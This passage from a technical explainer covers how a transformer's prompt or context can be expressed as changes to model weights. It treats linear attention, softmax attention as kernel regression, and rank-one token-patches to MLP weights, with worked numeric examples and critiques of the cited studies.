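Their tests on linear-attention models confirm the algebra. Across five model sizes, the converted model without the prompt gave the same outputs as the original with it, up to rounding (relative errors between 0.0000003 and 0.000004). They also trained a 12-layer model on strings of letters in which each trigger letter has the same successor throughout a string, but the successor changes between strings, so the model has to get the pairings from the context. It predicted the successors with 99.95% accuracy when the prompt contained them and 2.23% when it did not, which is close to guessing among 52 letters. After conversion, it scored 99.95% without the prompt.

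The method is only approximate for ordinary softmax models. Chen and colleagues replaced the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k) for the prompt's tokens alone, and added the resulting biases to GPT-2. Without the prompt, GPT-2's output scores differed from the prompted ones by 16.56%. The biases reduced this to 9.17%, which is still more than half of the original gap. In one example, the prompt stated that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and GPT-2 had to continue "He is the CEO of". It named Microsoft when given either the prompt or the biases, but named a cryptocurrency exchange without them. Chen and colleagues published only three such examples and did not measure accuracy on any task, so it is hard to tell how much of a prompt's usefulness the biases preserve. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards.

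"Conversion to model weights" slightly overstates what happens, even in the exact case. Chen and colleagues note that the biases amount to a different starting value for S and z, so the converted model begins in the state it would have reached after processing the prompt. A softmax model can do the same by saving the prompt's keys and values, but these take more space as the prompt gets longer, while the biases stay the same size.

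### Deployed models with linear attention

Linear attention was mostly a research topic when Chen and colleagues wrote, but large models now use it in most of their layers. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. SGLang's usage guide, *Kimi K3*, reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers use this mechanism and 24 use a form of full attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same three-to-one mixture for a smaller model.

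Kimi Delta Attention combines the delta rule with forgetting. In the notation of *SWGDN* (2026), which compares several such rules, each token first shrinks the stored matrix and then corrects it:

S̄ = S Diag(α)

S_new = S̄ + β(v − S̄k)kᵀ

The vector α holds a separate decay rate for each key coordinate, whereas an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, uses a single rate for the whole matrix. In the AliceAI experiments, on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to separate rates improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

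In plain linear attention, the context's contribution ΔW stays in the sum for as long as the text continues. Decay shrinks it, and if decay multiplies it by 0.9 at each token, about 35% would be left after ten tokens. The correction step can also overwrite it. In the earlier example with β = 1, the second token leaves the matrix [[0,0],[5,0]] whether or not the context token came first, so the context no longer has any effect. A context's contribution at a given query token therefore depends on the text between them, even without a softmax.

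One can still replace the context in such a layer by loading the matrix S that the context produced as the starting state, then letting later tokens decay and correct S as usual. Kimi's layers also contain short convolutions, which mix neighboring tokens, so one would need to keep their last few inputs too. Adding a fixed ΔW at every later token would be wrong, because ΔW would never decay. Kimi K3's other 24 layers use softmax, so the fixed-size states of its linear layers cannot replace a prompt by themselves.

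## Softmax attention as kernel regression

In plain linear attention, a context adds one fixed matrix to the layer. Softmax attention is instead exactly equivalent to kernel regression, an older method that computes each output by comparing the query with a set of stored examples. The context supplies these examples.

### The Nadaraya-Watson estimator

Suppose we have examples (x₁,y₁), …, (xₙ,yₙ) and want to predict y at a new input x. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which dates from 1964, averages the known labels and gives more weight to examples that resemble x:

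ŷ(x) = Σ K(x,xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ K(x,xᵢ)

The kernel K measures similarity. If we replace x with the query, the xᵢ with the keys and the labels with the values, and set K(q,k) = exp(q·k/√d), the kernel regression formula becomes the softmax attention formula. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) states this identity for one head with its projection matrices held fixed.

Take two one-dimensional keys, 0 and 1, with labels 0 and 1. A query q gives them weights of exp(0) = 1 and exp(q), so

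ŷ(q) = exp(q) / (1 + exp(q))

The prediction is 3/4 = 0.75 at q = ln 3, and 1/2 = 0.5 at q = 0. The second result looks odd, because the query 0 coincides with the key whose label is 0. A dot product doesn't measure closeness, though. Leaving out the √d,

exp(q·k) = exp(−‖q − k‖²/2) × exp(‖q‖²/2) × exp(‖k‖²/2)

The first factor is the Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between the query and the key. The second is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. The third does not cancel, and it gives more weight to keys with larger norms. At q = 0, the Gaussian kernel alone would give weights of 1 and 0.61, for a prediction of 0.38. The third factor multiplies the second weight by 1.65, restoring it to 1.

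Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, conclude that softmax attention is a proper local regression only if all queries and keys have unit length. Many large models rescale them this way to stabilize training. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, reply that this isn't strictly necessary, since the extra factor that otherwise appears can serve as a positional term and the vectors' lengths can adjust the kernel's bandwidth. The algebra also requires only that the keys have equal length, because the query's factor cancels in the normalization. The Nadaraya-Watson form holds for any lengths if the kernel need not be a function of distance.

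In kernel regression terms, A(x) from the earlier split is the prediction from the remaining tokens, c(x) is the prediction from the context, and the gate is the context's share of the total kernel weight.

### An asymmetric kernel and learned labels

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, used this form to describe attention in general. Their definition has a nonnegative kernel, a function that produces the values, and a mask that sets which tokens each query can attend to. They note in a footnote that they use "kernel" loosely. Strictly, a kernel must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, so it equals a dot product φ(a)·φ(b) with the same features φ on both sides. The function exp(q·k) meets this condition as a function of q and k. But attention computes q and k from hidden states with two different matrices, so the score from token a to token b can be high when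 the score from b to a is low. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric, indefinite kernel.

To find out whether the asymmetry matters in practice, Tsai and colleagues trained models with separate query and key matrices and with a shared one. They also varied the kernel:

| Kernel | German–English translation, BLEU (separate / shared) | WikiText-103, perplexity (separate / shared) |
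| --- | --- | --- |
| q·k | did not converge | did not converge |
| (q·k)² | 32.72 / 32.43 | 25.91 / 26.25 |
| exp(q·k/√d) | 33.98 / 33.78 | 24.10 / 24.01 |
| exp(−‖q − k‖²/√d) | 34.26 / 34.14 | 24.13 / 24.21 |

Sharing the matrix made little difference. The choice of kernel mattered more, and the two exponential kernels did best. Tsai and colleagues attribute the plain dot product's failure to negative weights, which a kernel average doesn't allow. They still divided by the sum of the weights, which negative weights can bring close to zero. Linear attention without normalization avoids this problem. The models were small, but the results suggest that asymmetry weakens the analogy only slightly.

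The labels are a bigger difference. In classical kernel regression they are observed, whereas in attention the values are hidden states multiplied by a trained matrix. Training also shapes the similarity measure. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which uses only the distance between inputs, with attention, which learns its measure of similarity from the responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading too much into the word "kernel", because attention compares hidden states that have already mixed information from the whole prefix. Altering the first demonstration in a deep transformer's prompt can therefore change the keys and values of every later one, whereas an example in a classical dataset can be altered without changing the others.

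### Fitting a regression for each query

The Nadaraya-Watson estimator is nonparametric, meaning that it keeps its examples and uses them for each prediction. Attention does the same with the stored keys and values. Linear regression, by contrast, summarizes its examples in a fixed set of coefficients, after which the examples are no longer needed.

Wang, Shi and Fox place both kinds of attention in one framework. A layer fits a function from keys to values while it processes the text, then applies that function to the query. Layers differ in how they weight the pairs, which functions they allow and how they do the fitting. Softmax attention fits a constant m separately for each query, by minimizing

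Σ K(q,kᵢ)‖vᵢ − m‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average, so softmax attention solves this problem exactly. Linear attention fits one matrix for all queries, and its fit is only approximate. The least-squares matrix is (Σvᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σkᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹, but linear attention omits the inverse, which would correct for correlations between the coordinates of the keys. The remaining factor, Σvᵢkᵢᵀ, is the result of one gradient step on the squared error, starting from zero.

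"Kernel regression" can also mean least squares with kernel features, which is a different estimator. On the two-key example it gives (exp(q) − 1)/(e − 1), which returns each stored label at its own key. Softmax attention returns 0.5 and 0.73 at those keys instead of 0 and 1. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, prove that adapting parameters to a context is equivalent to kernel ridge regression, the regularized form of least squares. Their proof assumes squared loss, linear prediction heads and fixed features. A single softmax average doesn't compute the kernel ridge estimator.

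Whole models may get closer to Gaussian process regression, which does correct for correlated examples. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave pretrained models numerical examples of unknown functions. The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression and well below the errors from copying the nearest example's label.

Wang, Shi and Fox also tested layers without any trained parameters. They generated a 256-step series of 64-dimensional vectors whose dynamics changed a quarter of the way through, and had each layer predict the next vector from the earlier ones. Softmax attention adapted quickly, because the old keys no longer resembled the new queries. Least squares without forgetting kept a high error after the change, and linear attention did worst. This confirms that the layers perform regression when their keys and values are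 set up as a regression problem, but it doesn't show whether a language model's keys and values pose a useful one.

Zuo and colleagues compare error rates for n noisy examples of a smooth function with d inputs. If the function isn't linear, the error of a single linear fit doesn't shrink to zero as n grows. The Nadaraya-Watson error falls in proportion to n^(−3/(d+3)) under conditions they specify. At that rate, halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many examples when d = 1, and about five million times as many when d = 64, a common key length, which is more than any prompt holds. If attention predicts well from a handful of demonstrations, it must be mostly because the trained layers before it have given relevant tokens similar keys.

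An average also can't fall outside the range of the stored values, which causes errors near the edge of the data. Both groups propose fitting a line instead of a constant around each query. In Zuo and colleagues' theory, this improves the rate to n^(−4/(d+4)), but the layer still has to store every key and value.

### A weight update with infinitely many features

The kernel form leads back to weight updates through the series for the exponential:

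exp(q·k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2 + (q·k)³/6 + …

Each power is a dot product. For instance, (q·k)² is the dot product of a vector listing all products of two coordinates of q with the corresponding vector for k. Stacking these vectors, with suitable scaling, gives a feature map φ that has infinitely many entries and satisfies exp(q·k) = φ(q)·φ(k). With this φ, the earlier formula for normalized linear attention applies exactly to softmax. So a context in a softmax layer also adds a matrix S_C, the sum of its vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ, that is the same for every query. But S_C has infinitely many columns, and the denominator still depends on the query and the remaining tokens.

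The first two terms of the series correspond to simpler ways of replacing a prompt. The leading 1 adds the unweighted sum of the context's values to the numerator. This vector is the same for every query, much like constant steering. The next term adds the fixed weight change of plain linear attention, Σvᵢkᵢᵀ, applied to the query q. The later terms, which neither replacement captures, are small when the scores are close to zero and the query therefore attends almost evenly to everything.

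*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) derives this expansion term by term and tests it by training language models with about 300 million parameters. Models that kept powers up to the tenth had almost the same loss as softmax models, while several kinds of linear attention did clearly worse. Dividing each output by its own vector length instead of the softmax denominator worked as well as softmax. Dividing by the number of tokens, which doesn't depend on the query, gave a similar loss but made training unstable. A good language model may therefore not need the exact softmax denominator, but anyone replacing a prompt in a model trained with softmax still has to account for it.

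### What a finite summary costs

Cutting the series off makes S_C finite. In the two-key example, the predictions then become:

| Highest power kept | Query ln 3 | Query −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | undefined (0 in the denominator) |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.12 |

A few terms of the exponential's series are enough for the first query. For the second, the truncated series can give negative weights, so the weighted "average" of 0 and 1 comes out at −0.5.

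The number of features grows quickly. *Free Energy Mixer* (2026) counts the distinct products of up to N coordinates as the binomial coefficient (N+d choose d). For d = 64, this is 2,145 when N = 2 and about 700 billion when N = 10. If the values also have 64 entries, even the summary for N = 2 takes as much space as the keys and values of about 1,090 tokens, so for a shorter prompt, storing the keys and values takes less space.

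Low powers can still work if the scores stay small. *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (2024) found that second-degree features nearly matched softmax in its tests, which included a BERT model whose query–key products stayed within a range where the approximation worked well. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) instead draws random vectors ω and uses positive random features of the form exp(ω·x − ‖x‖²/2), whose products equal exp(q·k) on average. But *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes that such projections blur attention concentrated on a few tokens. Chen and colleagues also used a finite feature map in their approximate conversion of GPT-2.

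A better feature map could help, but every map has limits. Opazo (2026), in *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention*, considers a task on sequences of m-bit strings. For each string, the layer must output its smallest overlap with any string in the sequence, where the overlap of two strings is the number of positions where both have a 1.

Let x be the query, y a string with overlap 0 and z one with overlap 3. The correct answers for the sequences (x,y,y), (x,z,z) and (x,y,z) are 0, 3 and 0. Each token contributes a fixed amount to the numerator, so the numerators for the first two sequences add up to exactly twice the numerator for the third. All three answers can be within 1/2 of correct only if y gets more than twice the weight of z. Each further gap of three in overlap requires another factor of two, so the weights must vary exponentially, and a small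 number of features can't produce such weights for many different queries. At m = 168, one head needs at least 32,768 features, whereas softmax can do the task with 168-dimensional queries and keys. The bound applies to one layer with a linear readout and nonnegative weights. Opazo shows that a single feature is enough if the readout is unrestricted.

Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, rule out a wider range of methods, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems. If the values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. Once the key length grows like log n and the entries like √(log n), no method can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs in much less than the usual n² time. Even after the stored keys and values have been preprocessed, each query still takes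 close to n steps in the worst case. This rules out compact summaries that are quick to use and accurate for every long context and every query. It doesn't rule out summaries that work on typical text, or on vectors with small entries, for which fast and accurate methods exist.

### Kernel regression in a pretrained model

The results so far concern single layers, but Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, make a claim about the whole task of predicting a label from demonstrations. They model pretraining text as the output of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from token to token and determines which tokens are likely. They assume that each task starts from its own state, that separators between demonstrations restart the process, and that tasks differ enough to be told apart.

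Han and colleagues' theorem compares two predictions for a new input. One comes from an ideal Bayesian predictor that knows the pretraining distribution. The other is a Nadaraya-Watson average of the demonstrations' labels, weighted by a kernel that compares how each input text transforms the hidden state. With high probability, the predictions differ by at most η²ε plus a term that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, where η bounds the size of those transformations and ε measures how far the task's text departs from the pretraining text. Because η²ε doesn't shrink with more demonstrations, the predictions need not converge, although Han and colleagues describe the result as convergence. The theorem also doesn't involve transformers. Its kernel is a dot product, and Han and colleagues call its match with exp(q·k) a loose analogy.

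They looked for this computation in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. For each head, they took its largest attention weight within each demonstration, used these weights to average the labels, and checked whether the label with the highest total weight matched the model's own answer. The best head for each task matched on 86.4% of movie-review sentiment examples (89.2% in their text), 62.8% of MNLI examples, and 73% to 84% of examples in four other tasks. A single head used for all six tasks matched on 62% to 82%. Attention also concentrated on the label tokens, as the theory predicts.

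These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Picking the best of 448 heads inflates the match, and on the three tasks about tweets GPT-J was right only 52% to 54% of the time. The MNLI figures are also hard to reconcile. The single head's label average was reportedly right on 80.8% of examples and GPT-J on 38.3%. If both were scored on the same examples, they could agree on at most 57.5% of them, but the reported agreement is 62.2%.

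Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain two known effects. Models often do well even when the demonstrations have random labels, and their answers depend on the order of the demonstrations, which doesn't affect a kernel average. Order is less of a problem for the single-layer identity, because the keys can include positions. Tsai and colleagues also prove that masked attention is sensitive to order even without positions in the keys, since each token can attend only to those before it. Random labels are harder to explain, because averaging them should give random answers. Han and colleagues suggest that the model also uses other cues in the text. If so, averaging labels is only part of what it does with a prompt, and their evidence can't show how large a part because they didn't disable the heads that matched best.

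## Writing the context as a rank-one change to the next layer's weights

A softmax layer would need a matrix with infinitely many columns to store a context's contribution for every possible query. For a single query token, a much smaller change to the model's existing weights is enough. Dherin and colleagues leave the attention layer unchanged and modify W, the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows it. Their change has rank one regardless of the context's length, but it differs from one query token to the next.

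### The token-patch

Take a block without skip connections or normalization, so that the MLP reads the attention output directly. Write δ for the context shift, A(C,x) − A(x). With the context present, the MLP starts by computing WA(C,x), and its later steps depend on the context only through this product. To get the same output without the context, we need a matrix ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)A(x) = WA(C,x)

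Subtracting WA(x) from both sides leaves

ΔW A(x) = Wδ

So ΔW has to turn one known vector, A(x), into another, Wδ. The token-patch does this with a column times a row:

ΔW = (Wδ)A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying this matrix by A(x) produces the factor A(x)ᵀA(x), which equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels the denominator. Only Wδ remains.

In the earlier example with one context token, A(x) was (1,0) and the shift was (−0.75, 1.5). If W is the identity matrix, then

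ΔW = (−0.75, 1.5)ᵀ(1, 0) = [[−0.75, 0], [1.5, 0]]

W + ΔW = [[0.25, 0], [1.5, 1]]

Applied to (1,0), the patched matrix gives (0.25, 1.5), which is the attention output with the context.

The derivation uses the outputs A(C,x) and A(x) but doesn't depend on how attention computes them. Dherin and colleagues note that the theorem therefore also holds for recurrent networks, state space models and any other layer that can process an input with or without a context. The theorem also covers removing only part of a prompt. For example, the shop from the introduction could delete "Answer politely." and keep its other instructions. A(x) would then be the attention output over everything that remains.

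The patch changes with the query token. Suppose a second token has the same key and value as the first, but its query is (0,0) instead of (ln 3, 0). It gives the context half of its attention, so its shift is (−0.5, 1) and its patch is [[−0.5, 0], [1, 0]]. Both tokens have A(x) = (1,0), and a matrix can send (1,0) to only one place. In this simplified block, then, no single matrix works for both tokens. (In a block with skip connections, the two MLP inputs would usually differ, so this particular conflict would not arise.)

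The token-patch theorem also requires A(x) to be nonzero, because every matrix sends the zero vector to zero. This weakens Dherin and colleagues' suggestion that MLP weights avoid the limitation that Chen and colleagues found for key and value matrices. Chen and colleagues' counterexample had hidden states of zero, which the theorem excludes. The theorem allows a new matrix for every token, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted a single change that works for every input. So it does not show that MLP weights can store a prompt in a way that attention weights can't. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a single fixed update probably cannot represent the context exactly.

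### The smallest matrix that works

Many matrices ΔW satisfy ΔW A(x) = Wδ. Dherin and colleagues prove that theirs has the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They use Lagrange multipliers, but one can also see the result row by row.

Let M be any matrix with MA(x) = Wδ. Its i-th row must have a dot product with A(x) equal to the i-th entry of Wδ. Split the row into a part along A(x) and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to the dot product, so the condition fixes the part along A(x) completely and leaves the rest free. Any perpendicular part makes the row longer, so the shortest possible row is

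(Wδ)ᵢA(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

This is the i-th row of the token-patch. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared row lengths, so the token-patch is the unique solution with the smallest norm.

The patch's norm is ‖Wδ‖ / ‖A(x)‖, or about 1.68 in the example. When A(x) is short, even a modest shift requires a large patch.

Numerical analysts have used the same kind of update since 1965, when C. G. Broyden described a method for solving systems of nonlinear equations. The method keeps a matrix that estimates how the outputs respond to the inputs. After each step, it makes the smallest change to that matrix, again in the Frobenius norm, that fits the latest observation.

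"Smallest" refers to the size of the matrix entries, not their effect on the model. The patched matrix gives the same output as before for inputs orthogonal to A(x), which Dherin and colleagues call a conservative update. In the example, (0,1) still goes to (0,1). For every other input, the patch adds some multiple of Wδ to the output, whether or not the context would have affected that input. For example, (1,1) now goes to (0.25, 2.5).

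### How much freedom the condition leaves

If M is any matrix that sends A(x) to zero, then ΔW + M works just as well as ΔW. In the example, such matrices have zeros in their first column, so every matrix of the form

[[−0.75, a], [1.5, b]]

reproduces the context's effect at x. With a = 5 and b = −7, the patched W still sends (1,0) to (0.25, 1.5), but sends (0,1) to (5, −6). The context determines the first column and says nothing about the second.

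At realistic sizes, matching the context at one token leaves W mostly undetermined. In a model that Dherin and colleagues tested, W has 128 rows and 32 columns, so the match imposes 128 equations on 4,096 entries and leaves 3,968 degrees of freedom.

Requiring rank one narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Dherin and colleagues show that the rank-one solutions are

ΔW = (Wδ)wᵀ / (w·A(x))

for any vector w that isn't orthogonal to A(x). The column always points along Wδ, but the row can point almost anywhere. Choosing w = (1,1) in the example gives [[−0.75, −0.75], [1.5, 1.5]], whose norm is about 2.37. Only the demand for the smallest norm makes w parallel to A(x). This affects later comparisons with gradient training, because the angle between a token-patch and a gradient update depends partly on that choice of row.

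Dherin and colleagues themselves derive a different patch by removing the context one token at a time. For a context of n tokens, they remove the earliest token, patch W to make up for it, remove the next token, patch the already patched matrix, and so on. Each patch multiplies the current matrix on the right, so the final weights are

W(I + P₁)(I + P₂) … (I + Pₙ)

where I is the identity matrix. Each Pᵢ is a column times a row. The column is the shift due to token i, and the row is the attention output after removing token i, divided by that output's squared length.

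Suppose that the context in the example has two copies of the same token. The gate is then 6/7 and the attention output is (1/7, 12/7), or about (0.14, 1.71). The two procedures give

| Procedure | Patched weights |
| --- | --- |
| Remove both context tokens together | [[0.14, 0], [1.71, 1]] |
| Remove them one at a time | [[0.14, −0.07], [1.71, 1.14]] |

The first columns agree, as they must, but the second columns differ. With more varied context tokens, the one-at-a-time change can also have rank greater than one.

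Dherin and colleagues hope this factorization could support a formal theory of prompt engineering, in which pieces of text correspond to matrices and joining texts means multiplying their matrices. But each Pᵢ depends on the query token and on all the tokens after token i, since these determine the attention output in its row. The instruction "Answer politely" would therefore have no fixed matrix that one could reuse across prompts. The same limitation applies to their description of the patch's growth as a series of gradient steps. The loss at each step is linear in W, like the loss constructed earlier for linear attention, and has no minimum.

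### Skip connections require a second correction

In an actual transformer block, the attention output reaches the next layer by two routes, through the MLP and through the residual stream. Let A now include the token's own state, as Dherin and colleagues do for realistic blocks. Leaving out the final normalization, the block computes

A + W′g(WA + b) + b′

The token-patch corrects only the term inside the MLP. The residual stream still carries A(x) instead of A(C,x), so the output is off by δ. Dherin and colleagues fix this by adding δ to b′, the constant vector added at the end of the MLP.

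The numbers from the example show both corrections at work. Let W and W′ be identity matrices, g = max(0, ·), and both constant vectors zero:

| Run | Residual stream | MLP output | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the context | (0.25, 1.5) | (0.25, 1.5) | (0.5, 3) |
| Without the context | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Without the context, W patched | (1, 0) | (0.25, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.5) |
| Without the context, W patched, δ added to b′ | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 3) | (0.5, 3) |

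Adding δ to b′ has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream after the block. Dherin and colleagues therefore liken this correction to a steering vector, in particular to the "task vectors" that other researchers have extracted from prompts with demonstrations. Both methods add a vector at the same place, but δ has to change from token to token.

The split between a weight change and a vector is also a matter of convention. Adding δ to the state before the MLP would correct both routes at once and leave W unchanged. Alternatively, we could add Wδ to the constant vector b inside the MLP, because ΔW A(x) equals Wδ. At a single token, a rank-one weight change is equivalent to an added vector. They differ only at other tokens, where a change to b still adds Wδ in full, while the token-patch adds a multiple of Wδ that depends on the token's overlap with A(x).

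The corrections extend to a stack of blocks because each corrected block passes the right state to the next, which is also why context shifts can replace a prompt layer by layer.

To check this, Dherin and colleagues trained a 10-layer transformer with 32-dimensional states to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt. They compared the ordinary run with context to a patched run without it. Over 100 test problems, the outputs of the intermediate blocks agreed to about 10⁻⁶, which is about the size of rounding error.

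### Other positions and normalization

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to every token position, to blocks after the first, and to blocks that normalize before each layer, which is the standard design. Innocenti and Achour point out that the blocks in Dherin and colleagues' paper did not match this design, and that an early version of that paper left the token's own state out of the MLP's input. The current version includes it, but the 10-layer test model still normalized after each addition, as the original transformer did, although Dherin and colleagues call it by the newer design's name.

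Normalizing before the MLP separates two quantities that were the same until now. Let u and u_C be the states in the residual stream after attention, without and with the context, and let z and z_C be the same states after normalization. The MLP reads z, but the residual stream carries u, so the corrections become

ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Δb′ = u_C − u

In the earlier example, u = (1, 0) and u_C = (0.25, 1.5). RMSNorm without a learned scale turns them into z = (1.41, 0) and z_C = (0.23, 1.39). With W the identity, the patch becomes about [[−0.84, 0], [0.99, 0]], while the vector for the residual stream remains (−0.75, 1.5). The patch is again exact and of rank one, but it no longer follows from the shift alone, because normalization depends on the whole state.

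For later blocks, Innocenti and Achour apply the same formulas to the states entering each block, which they describe as refined versions of the original context and query.

The extension to all positions compares each token's output with the output of a run on the query token alone, rather than with the output for the same token without the context. To reproduce the output at position i, the patch must therefore make up for both the missing context and the difference between token i and the query token. In a block without normalization, this adds the term (token i's state − the query's state) to the shift in both formulas.

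So with a suitable patch, a block that receives only the question's last token can produce the output for the instruction's first word. The algebra holds for any pair of nonzero inputs, whether or not a context connects them, so the existence of a patch is not by itself evidence that the model has adapted to anything.

They also prove that the tall matrix formed by stacking the patches for all positions still has rank one. This follows from the choice of comparison, because every patch has the same row, which comes from the lone query token. If each token had its own comparison run, the rows would differ and the stacked matrix would generally have a higher rank.

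Innocenti and Achour verified the formulas on a 5-layer transformer trained on regression problems with 50 examples and a query. The patched and ordinary runs gave matching losses throughout training. The identity also held for a version with normalization before each layer, though they found it harder to make that model generalize well.

They also measured how similar the patches are, using cosine similarity with each matrix treated as one long vector. For a given problem, the pattern of similarities between token positions looked much the same in every block. The patches for the last token showed no consistent pattern from block to block. Since all patches within a block have the same row, the first measurement compares only their columns. That comparison gives a little information about the trained model, unlike the check of the identity, but the models were tiny and the patterns were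 compared only by eye.

### Gemma and other current models

Many current language models use gated MLPs with more than one input matrix and no constant vectors. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2026), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues derive patches for such designs, starting with Google's Gemma models.

A Gemma block normalizes the state u to get z and multiplies z by two matrices, W_gate and W_up. It applies a nonlinear function to the first product, multiplies the result entry by entry by the second product, and maps that back to the model's width with a matrix W_down. RMSNorm then normalizes this output to a vector y and multiplies each entry of y by the matching entry of a learned scale vector m. The block adds the result to u.

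Three updates are enough to replace the context at one token:

ΔW_gate = W_gate(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

ΔW_up = W_up(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Δm = (u_C − u) / y, dividing entry by entry

The first two are token-patches. They give the MLP the same internal values as in the run with the context, so y is the same. The block then outputs u + (m + Δm) y. Since Δm y = u_C − u, this equals u_C + m y, the output with the context.

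Dividing by y causes problems when an entry of y is close to zero. Suppose the missing shift is (−0.75, 1.5) and y = (1.41, 0.01). Then Δm is about (−0.53, 150). If a rounding error moves the small entry from 0.01 to 0.012, the second correction becomes 1.8 instead of 1.5. If the entry is exactly zero, no Δm can produce the 1.5 shift.

Goldwaser and colleagues therefore also give a more stable version. They find the normalized vector that comes closest to the required output after scaling by m, and make a rank-one change to W_down so that the MLP produces it. Changing the scale vector then corrects only the remaining error. With m = (1,1) in the example, the required output is (0.66, 1.51) and the closest vector that RMSNorm can produce is (0.57, 1.29). The change to the scale vector is then Δm = (0.17, 0.17) instead of (−0.53, 150).

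### When a patch exists

Goldwaser and colleagues turn the two steps of the Gemma derivation into general conditions. They write a block as u + g(f(u)), where f is the inner part of the MLP and g is the outer part.

The inner part, f, is input-controllable if changing its parameters can always have the same effect on its output as changing its input. That is, for any two nonzero inputs, some new parameters make f return for the first input what it originally returned for the second. Any function that begins by multiplying its input by matrices has this property, because we can adjust each matrix so that multiplying it by the first input gives what the original matrix gave for the second.

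The outer part is output-controllable if, for any fixed nonzero input, a change to its parameters can add any vector to its output. If both conditions hold and the relevant states are nonzero, an exact patch exists. The patch first changes f so that it gives the same result without the context as with it, then changes g to supply the shift missing from the residual stream.

The second change depends on the parameters that the design happens to have. Here s = u_C − u is the missing vector, and y is the vector that enters the output matrix or the scale vector:

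| End of the block | Change that adds s | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant vector | Add s to it | The original transformer |
| Output matrix | Add syᵀ / ‖y‖² | Llama, Falcon |
| Scale vector after normalization | Add s / y, entry by entry | Gemma |
| Several experts, weighted by a router | Add s / S to each active expert's output, where S is the sum of the router's weights | Mixtral |

The correction that looks like a steering vector in the first row becomes another rank-one weight change in the second. Neither form describes the model's computation more accurately than the other, because neither change occurs when the model runs with the context.

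In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel, and both take the state that enters the block as input. The MLP therefore doesn't receive the attention output of its own block. Its input matrices need no change, but its output has to supply the whole shift.

An exact patch may not exist if a block ends with RMSNorm and a fixed scale vector m. In the example with m = (1,1), every output of RMSNorm has length √2 ≈ 1.41, but the required output (0.66, 1.51) has length 1.65, so no change to the matrices inside the MLP can produce it. In general, with states of dimension d, two outputs of such a layer can differ by at most 2√d times the largest absolute entry of m. The shift from attention has no such limit, because scaling up weights elsewhere in the model can make it arbitrarily large. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model with this design.

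### Patching a whole model, one token at a time

For a model with many layers, the algorithm needs the states from a run with the full prompt. It then runs the shortened prompt through the model one block at a time. At each block, it computes the patches that make the query token's state match its state in the full-prompt run, and applies them before moving to the next block.

Each patch must be computed after the earlier ones are applied. Computing them all from two unmodified runs would cause the same double counting as adding accumulated differences in every layer. Patched weights also process the other tokens in the shortened prompt, for which they are not correct, and the query token attends to those tokens in the next layer. Computing the patches in order corrects the resulting error at the query token too, because each patch accounts for whatever difference remains there.

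Patching only the last block is enough in principle, and its correction would then include the context's effects in all earlier layers. This was numerically unreliable for Gemma, but patching the last few blocks worked well. With the stable version, starting the patches at a later block made the matrix changes smaller and the changes to the scale vectors larger by several orders of magnitude. Starting at an early block gave the smallest changes overall.

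Goldwaser and colleagues tested the patches on Gemma 3 1B with five short writing prompts, including requests for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot and an explanation of a computer bug for a 16th-century peasant. At each step, they compared the original model's most probable next token with the patched model's. Only the original model had the prompt.

The two models matched on every token in float32, which keeps about seven significant digits. In bfloat16, which is common in practice but keeps two or three, they matched on 87.5% of tokens with the simple patches and on 100% with the stable version. Falcon-7B, which has no normalization after the MLP, matched on every token in bfloat16 without the stable version. The patches also worked for Gemma 3 4B when the context included an image.

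One of the prompts asked for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without using the letter "e". The original model did not follow this constraint, and the patched model gave the same answer. The patches reproduce the prompt's effect on the output, even when the model doesn't follow the prompt's instructions.

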